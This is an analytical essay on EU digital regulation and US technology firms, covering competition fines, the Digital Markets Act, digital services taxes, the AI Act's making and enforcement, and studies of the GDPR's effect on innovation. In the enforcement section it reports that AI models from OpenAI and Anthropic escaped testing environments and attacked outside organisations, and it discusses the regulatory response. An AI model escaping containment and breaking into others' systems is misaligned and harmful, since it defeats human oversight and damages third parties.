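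The Chamber thinks this makes the EU look worse. Executives know that price-fixing is illegal, whereas a dominant company may learn that it has broken the law only when the Commission says so. Yet fines averaged €233 million in cartel cases and more than €1 billion in abuse cases against American companies. The Chamber is right that the law on abuse is less clear, but the size of a fine depends mainly on the sales affected, and few cartels operate in markets as large as Google's. The Chamber also says that the Commission calculated its fines on American technology companies from their worldwide turnover, although that turnover normally only determines the maximum fine.

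Apple's fine in the Spotify case is harder to defend because the Commission added almost all of it as a discretionary lump sum. If officials treat American companies more harshly than others, they would most likely do so in decisions like this one, which have few European equivalents for comparison.

Some American critics call the fines a tariff in disguise. ITIF (2025) calculated that EU fines on American technology companies came to $6.7 billion in 2024, equal to nearly 20 percent of the EU's tariff revenue. National governments gain from the fines, which go into the EU budget and reduce what those governments pay in the following year. The Commission, which decides on the fines, cannot spend more as a result. A company can avoid a fine by changing its conduct, which it cannot do with a tariff, and the Commission has to return the money if it loses in court.

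### American cases against the same companies

American authorities have brought major cases against four of the five American companies that the EU named as gatekeepers in 2023, which suggests that the Commission did not choose its targets by nationality. The US Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020 and over advertising technology in 2023, and it sued Apple in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 and Amazon in 2023. The government won both Google cases in the trial courts and lost the Meta case in November 2025.

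Some American and European accusations are nearly identical. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for two advertising technologies, the tool publishers use to sell ad space and the exchange where it is sold. Five months later the European Commission fined Google for favouring the same exchange. Both the Justice Department and the Commission thought Google should sell part of the business. Epic Games sued Apple, and in 2021 an American court ordered Apple to let developers tell users about cheaper ways to pay. The Commission demanded the same three years later in the Spotify case.

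American courts also help explain why only Europe seems to fine these companies. In civil monopoly cases, the Justice Department can ask a judge to order a company to change its conduct or break up, but it cannot impose a fine. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, but the money they win does not appear in tables of government penalties.

The overlap is weaker evidence of how severe the EU is. Coppola, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, and Nazzini, a law professor in London, accept that some European cases would probably have failed under American law, because Article 102 forbids more kinds of conduct. But the EU applied that stricter law to European telecoms and energy companies long before Google became dominant.

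### Gatekeepers by nationality

The list of companies regulated under the Digital Markets Act is even more heavily American than the list under competition law. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* counts five American companies among the seven gatekeepers, and 21 American services among the 23 that the Act then covered. The other two gatekeepers are ByteDance, which is Chinese, and Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but owned by Booking Holdings of Connecticut. By ownership, then, six of the seven are American.

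All three companies that the Commission has fined under the Act, Apple, Meta and Google, are American. This is weak evidence of unequal enforcement, because three of the seven gatekeepers picked at random would all be American 29 percent of the time, or 57 percent if Booking.com counts as American. Any bias is more likely to lie in the law's definition of a gatekeeper.

ITIF argues that lawmakers set the thresholds to catch American firms and spare European ones. Its main evidence concerns Andreas Schwab, the Act's lead negotiator in the European Parliament. In 2021 he said that the law should focus on "the top five" companies and should not include a European one merely to appease the United States. His draft report also proposed raising the thresholds from the Commission's €6.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or €65 billion in market value to €10 billion and €100 billion. The final law set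 them at €7.5 billion and €75 billion.

Schwab clearly knew which companies the law would cover, and he was comfortable with the result. But he opposed adding a company because of its nationality, and doing so would itself have been discriminatory. His higher thresholds would have protected mid-sized companies of any nationality, and the final thresholds were much closer to the Commission's than to his.

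ITIF also objects that the Act measures size instead of market power, so that dominant European firms such as Spotify and SAP escape. But SAP had revenue of more than €34 billion in 2024 and easily passes the financial test. It escapes because it mostly sells software to businesses, while the Act mainly covers services that connect businesses with large numbers of consumers. A stronger criticism is that the Act's list of ten services covers the fields where American companies lead and leaves out business software and music streaming. The best reply is that complaints and earlier cases had concentrated on the listed services. SAP is also subject to ordinary competition law, and Auer's data include a case in which it had to make binding promises to the Commission.

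Similar laws in Britain, Japan and Germany also cover large American technology companies. ITIF prefers the British law of 2024, which requires regulators to find "substantial and entrenched market power" before they can impose rules on a company. By ITIF's account, British regulators have used it to designate Apple and Google, and Japan's law on smartphone software also applies to those two. Germany's authority has applied its own law to Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The British law's size threshold, a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, may partly explain the overlap. Other governments may also have copied Europe's choice of targets, as ITIF believes. But British regulators also had to find market power, which ITIF faults the EU's Act for ignoring, and they still designated large American companies.

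Large American companies have also gained from the Act. OpenAI can receive Google's search data and have its assistant work more closely with Android phones, and Epic Games can run its own app store on iPhones. A law meant to protect European industry would be badly designed if it gave American competitors the same rights. Schwab's remark therefore shows that lawmakers accepted an uneven burden, but it is much weaker evidence that they wanted to shelter European companies.

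### Digital services taxes

The evidence of protectionist intent is strongest for the digital services taxes that several European governments have introduced. The Commission proposed an EU-wide version in 2018, arguing that digital companies paid an average effective tax rate of 9.5 percent in the EU while traditional ones paid 23.2 percent. Economists disputed these figures, which came from models of hypothetical companies, not from tax records. But the underlying problem was real, because companies usually owe tax on profits where they have offices and staff. A platform could earn a great deal from French users and advertisers and record most of the profit in Ireland.

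France introduced its own tax in July 2019, after the EU version had failed. It takes 3 percent of a company's French revenue from online marketplaces and other services that connect users, and from advertising targeted with users' data. The tax applies to revenue instead of profit, so even a company that makes a loss has to pay. It covers only companies with at least €750 million of worldwide revenue from these services and at least €25 million in France.

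The two thresholds can treat similar businesses very differently. A French marketplace that earned €600 million a year, all of it in France, would pay nothing because it falls short of the worldwide threshold. A foreign marketplace that earned €800 million worldwide, including €30 million in France, would pay €900,000. If only the threshold for French revenue applied, the first company would owe twenty times as much as the second. The worldwide threshold therefore favours companies that operate mainly at home, and it has no obvious connection to fair taxation in France.

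French ministers made little effort to hide which companies their digital services tax was aimed at. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, and many others called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Le Maire said it would apply to about 30 companies, most of them American, with some Chinese and European ones, including one French company.

The Office of the US Trade Representative investigated France's digital services tax and reported in December 2019 that it discriminated against American companies. The office based this finding on French ministers' statements, the choice of taxed services and the revenue thresholds. It also objected that taxing revenue departed from normal international practice and was unusually burdensome. The United States then threatened tariffs on French goods. In January 2021 the office reached similar conclusions about the taxes in Austria,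 Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Digital services taxes were still on its list of unfair trade practices in April 2025, according to Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025).

The US Trade Representative both brought the case and decided it, and no neutral court has ruled on its findings. France had some good answers. The €750 million figure came from the Commission's 2018 proposal, and tax authorities around the world already used it to decide which multinationals must report their profits country by country. The tax also leaves out several businesses that American companies dominate, including cloud computing, video subscriptions and phone sales. Apple, one of the four companies in the tax's nickname, therefore pays it on some of its services but not on the iPhone, its main product.

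France almost certainly designed its digital services tax with American companies in mind, which makes it the clearest case of deliberate targeting among the European measures. It is less clear that France wanted to protect its own firms. It had few search engines or social networks to protect, and the government mainly wanted revenue and an answer to public anger about tax avoidance. French businesses also bore part of the cost, because Amazon responded by raising the fees it charges sellers on its French site by 3 percent.

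## How the AI Act was shaped

When the Commission began planning rules for AI in 2018, it focused more on uses of the technology, such as medical software and automated hiring, than on particular companies. The American developers of large models became a main subject of the negotiations only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By late 2023 France, Germany and Italy were asking for lighter rules on these models, and many observers thought they wanted to help European developers.

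### From ethics guidelines to product safety

The Commission's first AI strategy, of April 2018, aimed to increase investment, help workers whose jobs would change, and create an ethical and legal framework. The framework began as voluntary guidance. In April 2019 a group of 52 experts, many of them from industry, published ethics guidelines that set out principles for developers, such as human oversight, privacy and transparency. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member, complained that the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, had become mere "critical concerns" in the final text. Two years later, the Commission proposed banning one of these uses, the scoring of citizens by governments.

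Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president, but in February 2020 she published a White Paper, a consultation document, instead. It proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" of research centres, skills and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust" of binding rules for risky uses. The Commission argued that people and firms would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, so the rules would help the market grow. The Commission could propose those rules itself, but most of the money for research and skills had to come from governments and companies.

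In October 2020, 14 EU governments, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden, urged the Commission to start with voluntary labels and self-regulation rather than binding rules.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and modelled it on the EU's product-safety laws. Under those laws, a toy maker checks its toys against European standards on matters such as sharp edges, keeps the evidence on file and puts a "CE" mark on the box. Inspectors can check the toys once they are on sale. An independent body must check riskier products, such as many medical devices, before they go on sale. Manufacturers were already putting AI into such products, and Global Legal Post's *European Union* says that the wish to treat this embedded AI consistently had a "profound, structural impact" on the Act.

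This approach suited the Commission, because companies would pay for most of the checking and private standards bodies would write the technical details. But it caused trouble later, because product-safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have, and because companies cannot easily show that they comply until the standards exist.

### The risk tiers

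The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases; reading emotions at work or school | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High risk | Software for hiring, exams, credit decisions, policing or migration; safety parts of medical devices, lifts or toys | The maker must manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow human oversight and assess the system before sale |
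| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | None |

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, notes that detailed exceptions limit many of the AI Act's bans. For example, police may still use live facial recognition in public places in some serious cases.

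A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to test whether the software marks down women or older people, document the data behind it, log its decisions and let a recruiter overrule it. The company could do this assessment without an outside inspector. If the software only sorted applications by date, the company could argue that it posed no significant risk, but would have to record its reasons and register the system. In 2021 the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to fall into the high-risk tier.

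### General-purpose models and the November 2023 revolt

The 2021 proposal had no rules for models such as GPT-3, which can be used to summarise a novel or rank job applicants. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that policymakers decided to cover these models after the launch of ChatGPT. But national governments had started working on such rules a little earlier. France, then chairing the Council, proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022. Ministers adopted their common position six days after ChatGPT's launch and left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose AI.

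Parliament went much further in June 2023, when it adopted its version by 499 votes to 28. Makers of "foundation models", Parliament's name for large general-purpose models, would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, check their training data, and register their models with the EU. They would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works used for training.

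American companies had lobbied against such duties. In a paper to the Commission in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in risky ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on the companies that put a model to a risky use. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might have to stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the remark within days. In June, more than 150 executives from European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, wrote that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

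The dispute was largely about who should be responsible when one company builds on another's model. If a start-up in Lyon adapted GPT-4 to rank job applicants, the approach the American companies preferred would make the start-up responsible for bias in the system, although only OpenAI would know what data the model was trained on. Placing duties on OpenAI would give the start-up information it could not get itself. But OpenAI cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and a small European model developer would find it harder than OpenAI to pay for broad risk assessments.

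By October 2023 negotiators had roughly agreed on a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. It collapsed on 9 November, when some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). France led the opposition, with support from Germany and Italy.

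The three governments then circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the risk lay in the uses of AI, which the Act already covered, and not in the underlying technology. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the governments wanted no penalties at first. Officials would introduce them only if companies broke the codes systematically, and after studying the failures. A parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war".

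Many observers thought the governments were protecting two companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had raised €105 million before releasing a product, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had backing from SAP and Bosch. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that Cédric O, who led Mistral's lobbying, had been President Macron's digital minister until the year before, and that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog (2023) wrote that the governments had acted under pressure from European AI companies.

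The ties were real and the timing fits, but France had also favoured voluntary rules in 2020, before Mistral existed, and Italy had no comparable company to protect. The governments probably believed their argument about uses as well as wanting to help their firms. The episode fits poorly with the view that EU digital law simply targets American companies, because the measure France and Germany wanted for Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have spared OpenAI and Google too.

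Parliament refused to give way. Axel Voss, a German member, said even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties. Europe's creative industries supported Parliament because they wanted to know which works developers had used. AI experts warned the German government in a letter on 28 November against dropping foundation models from the law. Both sides also faced a deadline, because the European elections of June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and Commission, and the bill might not have survived.

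The Commission proposed a text that avoided the term "foundation models" and put duties on the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models". Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

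Parliament won binding duties enforced by fines. The three governments got weaker versions of several things they had asked for. Developers could use a code of practice to show compliance, and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Free, open models were exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they posed systemic risk. This exemption helped Mistral, which had given away its first models.

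Macron still criticised the deal three days later, saying that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. All 27 governments nevertheless approved the text on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of Parliament felt deceived, because the French government had defended Mistral as an independent European alternative to the American companies. Parliament passed the Act in March by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August.

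### The 10^25 threshold

Negotiators needed a test for systemic risk that a developer could apply before releasing a model. They chose the number of calculations used in training, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

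Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. The chips average only 40 percent of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

1. The chips could perform 20,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second at full speed.
2. At 40 percent, they perform 8 × 10^18.
3. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 million seconds.
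4. The total is 8 × 10^18 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold.

The developer would pass the threshold after about 15 days. A public supercomputer with 3,000 of the same chips would need more than three months, so the presumption was unlikely to affect many European researchers.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate models by other criteria. If the Commission rejects a developer's argument, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

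The first models to exceed the threshold were American. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, from a Californian start-up, as models known to exceed it. It then searched the releases of seven developers with enough hardware to train on this scale, of which six were American (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) and one, ByteDance, was Chinese. Anthropic, also American, has trained models above the threshold too. Europe has at least one such model, Mistral Large 2 from July 2024, which Epoch AI estimated took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

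Critics could fairly say that the threshold spared every European company when negotiators chose it, but Mistral passed it about seven months later. An American executive order of October 2023 had set a higher reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have covered no model then on the market. The European threshold covered GPT-4, which seems to be what the negotiators wanted.

The threshold is weak because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it appeared in December 2024, with roughly a third of the threshold's 10^25 operations. Ordinary models, meanwhile, now exceed the threshold as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The Commission can raise it without a new law.

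Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the modified version only if its changes took more than a third of the original training computation, and very few European companies will come close to that threshold.

### The code of practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to draft a code explaining how to meet them. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

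Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can follow it to show the Commission that it meets its duties, while other developers must show this by other means. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States and Cohere from Canada. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had tried to shield from binding duties, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer signed.

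The Act itself still binds Meta, and it also binds the Chinese companies if they offer their models in the EU. But ITM (2025), a media-law institute at the University of Münster, notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For those two years, the newest models face stricter rules than some older ones that people still use.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

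The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered the GDPR. Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest and passed them quickly. The amendments became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring, education and policing, 16 months later than originally planned. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. Companies with image, sound, video or text generators already on the market were also given four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output as artificial.

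The delay can last beyond these dates. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before its deadline may keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply, whatever their age.

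Lawmakers also made permanent changes. They relaxed a duty to train staff to use AI and gave mid-sized firms some of the relief that small ones already had. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that a feature which only improves convenience or efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk. They moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, a change German machine-builders wanted. They tightened the Act in other places, banning "nudification" tools and giving the Commission's AI Office more power over AI built into very large platforms.

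The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments that had not set up national authorities in time, and says that keeping the old date could have raised companies' costs significantly. This explanation is mostly convincing. The law requires, for example, that training data be sufficiently representative, and without a standard a small company would have to guess what that means or pay for legal advice that would also be uncertain. But late standards and missing authorities do not explain the permanent changes, such as the reclassification of machinery.

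European industry had the clearest influence. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be "no stop the clock" and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed a pause similar to the one the executives wanted, but only for the high-risk rules. By then the standards were clearly late, and France and Germany had also asked for a delay.

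Mario Draghi helped make the change respectable because no one could dismiss him as a lobbyist or an opponent of the EU. His 2024 report had criticised the burden of EU digital law, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk stage until Europe better understood the drawbacks. But companies and some governments had already been asking for a pause, so he probably did not cause the change.

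Washington's influence on the delay is harder to judge, because Washington applied much of its pressure in private. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Omnibus as a response to growing geopolitical competition, and the Trump administration had repeatedly attacked European digital rules. Its main complaint about the AI Act, however, made in the spring of 2025, concerned the rules for general-purpose models and the code of practice. Those rules fall mostly on American companies and would have been the obvious ones to delay if Washington had decided the matter, but they started on time. The duties that lawmakers postponed would have affected a German maker of medical devices as much as an American software company.

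### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can demand information and access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office says it will begin with informal technical talks and use these powers if talks are not enough.

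Voluntary cooperation had already been slow. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

Henna Virkkunen told members of Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is a small team for the job, although 60 outside scientists advise it. Staff numbers may matter more than the Act's wording, because the 29 European experts whom Ojanen and colleagues consulted in 2024 broadly agreed that the success of AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on technical details or scope.

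The office also has to choose among very different risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks ranging from chemical and nuclear incidents to manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the office should not devote all its resources to hacking and loss of control just because they make headlines.

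Its first test concerns those two risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

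On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any EU-based organisation.

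The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover research. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use. Lawyers pointed out in October that both incidents had happened during tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, reads the first exclusion narrowly in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). It argues that research aimed at a product is not purely scientific, so a company preparing a commercial model could not rely on the exclusion. Apollo Research accepts that the second exclusion covers experiments and training before any deployment, which makes it more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic. However, it counts use inside the company as deployment, so the Act may apply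 once a developer's own staff work with a model, even if no customer has seen it.

The answer could therefore depend on the details of each incident. If a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, it would be hard to argue that the test took place before the model reached the market. If only the test team had used the model, as a prototype, the company would have a strong case for exemption. Article 2(8) does not exempt tests "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits it poorly.

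The Commission can also argue that the duty to assess risks already applied. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, long before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court might hold that guidelines cannot override an exclusion in the law.

The exclusions for research and testing made sense to lawmakers who wanted to protect university experiments. They also follow from the product-safety model, since a product such as a toy cannot injure the public while it is still in the factory. But an AI agent can break into another company's computers during testing, a risk the Commission had little reason to plan for when it proposed the Act in 2021.

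A fine would take time even if the Commission opens a case this winter. Procedural rules in force since 10 August let a developer see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing before any decision (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the Digital Markets Act. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Google fine in July, so the Commission has political as well as legal reasons to choose its first case carefully.

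## Did regulation hold back European technology?

Critics usually say that Europe has few large technology companies because it regulates too much. Auer told Congress that Europe's lack of a technology sector is also a cause of its regulation, perhaps the main one. The history of the AI Act partly supports him, since France and Germany asked for lighter rules on AI models once they had promising developers of their own. But Hesse passed its data protection law in 1970, when Siemens still made computers, so the lack of an industry cannot be the only reason for the rules.

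The claim that rules prevent innovation is easier to test, because the GDPR began to apply on a single day, 25 May 2018, and economists have compared outcomes before and after.

### Venture investment after the GDPR

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, three economists in the United States, studied venture capital deals made from January 2014 to April 2019, in which investors bought shares in young companies. They found that the monthly number of deals in EU start-ups fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the association that published the study.

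That figure compares European deals with the number expected if they had grown as fast as American ones, so it does not mean that European deals fell by a quarter. Suppose EU start-ups closed 100 deals a month before the GDPR and 105 after it, while American start-ups went from 200 to 280. American deals grew by 40 percent, and at that pace Europe would have reached 140. The 105 deals are 25 percent below that level, although Europe had more deals than before. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and most studies of the GDPR use it.

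The relative fall was larger for start-ups that relied heavily on data (about 31 percent) and for early-stage deals (34 percent). Both patterns are consistent with the GDPR having caused the fall. But the comparison is valid only if Europe would otherwise have followed the American trend, and in 2018 a large American corporate tax cut also took effect and American investment in AI accelerated.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined which investors had pulled back. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent relative to American deals, and the money in them by 13 percent. The falls for EU investors were smaller and could not be distinguished from no change. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the American research network that issued the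 paper, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and says the pullback eased over time. Two of the economists had funding from the Data Catalyst Institute, an American technology-policy group.

In a newer version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of data with industries that use little. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as the American tax cut. They still found a 19.2 percent relative decline in data-heavy industries, for funding rounds with American investors and no European ones. The AI boom remains a problem for this design, because it raised American investment mostly in data-heavy industries. The later papers support the original finding in a narrower form, but they come from an overlapping group of economists and use data that end in 2019.

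### Apps and web trackers

The most dramatic estimate comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), who followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 percent. The number reaching 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have succeeded. Using a model of the market, the economists calculated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

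Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of these apps. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards and then removed old and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. Less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue came from Europe, so a European law was unlikely to be why a third of the world's apps disappeared.

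Janßen and colleagues had no control group, and they acknowledged that unaffected apps are hard to find because the GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app. The GDPR clearly eliminated some apps, but the estimate that it eliminated a third is not credible.

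A third group of studies covers trackers, the software that websites embed to measure visitors, place advertisements or show videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing as a French user. One week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside suppliers of such software, and the market for it had become 17 percent more concentrated.

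The number of contracts can fall while concentration rises because websites dropped small suppliers first. Suppose Google supplies 80 websites and four small firms supply 20 each. Google has half of the 160 contracts and each small firm has an eighth. Economists usually measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, which gives an index of 0.31 here. If Google then loses two websites and each small firm loses five, the number of contracts falls by 14 percent, but Google's share rises to 57 percent and the index rises by 17 percent, to 0.37. A law aimed partly at the largest collectors of data had strengthened Google and Facebook against their smaller competitors.

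Most of this effect was temporary. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites used 6 percent fewer suppliers and concentration was 6 percent higher. Regulators had fined nobody in this business by then, so websites may have decided they had been too cautious.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) used data up to the end of 2019 and found a more lasting effect. Tracking increased everywhere, but publishers subject to the GDPR had about four fewer trackers each than the control group by the end, a difference of 15 percent. The study found little effect on advertising trackers, the one category in which Johnson and colleagues had found a lasting change. The disagreement is unresolved. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026),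 a review of tracking research, concludes that the structure of the tracking business is largely unchanged and that the GDPR may have made it more concentrated.

### The effect on innovation in general

These results come mostly from businesses that depend on personal data. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a paper from the French data protection authority, warns against applying them to factories or traditional services. It cites a study that found that EU technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent but their sales did not fall. CNIL also argues that the GDPR cannot be both weakly enforced and very costly in the same country. That argument is weak, because a cautious company may abandon a project for fear of a fine that no regulator would have imposed.

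The most careful review of this research is *Innovation and the GDPR*, published in February 2026 by the German researchers Martin and von Grafenstein. They had expected to find modest effects at most, but they changed their minds. In surveys by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, at least 56 percent of responding companies in every year since 2020 said the GDPR had made an innovation project fail or stopped them from trying one. Bitkom's members want looser rules, but surveys by the research institute ZEW also found these effects, at lower rates.

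Economists have mostly found that the GDPR had a small effect on innovation. German firms' sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 percent. Medical research may have suffered more, though the evidence is largely anecdotal. One Scandinavian project spent more time on compliance than on research. The law also created a new industry of privacy-compliance software, but American companies dominate it.

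Martin and von Grafenstein reject a figure that European politicians often repeat. Mario Draghi said in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for EU firms compared with American ones (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). The figure comes from a study of a large cloud provider's customers, which found that by 2020 European customers stored 26 percent less data than the American trend implied and used 15 percent less computing power. The study assumed that the GDPR had made storage more expensive than computing, and calculated the extra cost from the shift between them. But the GDPR regulates computing with personal data as much as storing it. The fall was also largest among manufacturers, which use less personal data than software companies. The American AI boom may explain the gap better.

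### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi's larger argument, that the technology sector largely explained the productivity gap between the EU and the United States, does not depend on the 20 percent figure. He made it in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which von der Leyen had requested in 2023. Excluding the main digital industries, European productivity kept up with American productivity between 2000 and 2019. Lower productivity accounted for about 70 percent of the difference in income per person.

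Draghi noted that four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, among them SAP and the chip-machine maker ASML. He also reported that EU firms accounted for 7 percent of research spending by the leading software and internet companies, against 71 percent for American and 15 percent for Chinese firms, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Draghi report*. No EU company worth more than €100 billion had been founded from scratch in the previous 50 years.

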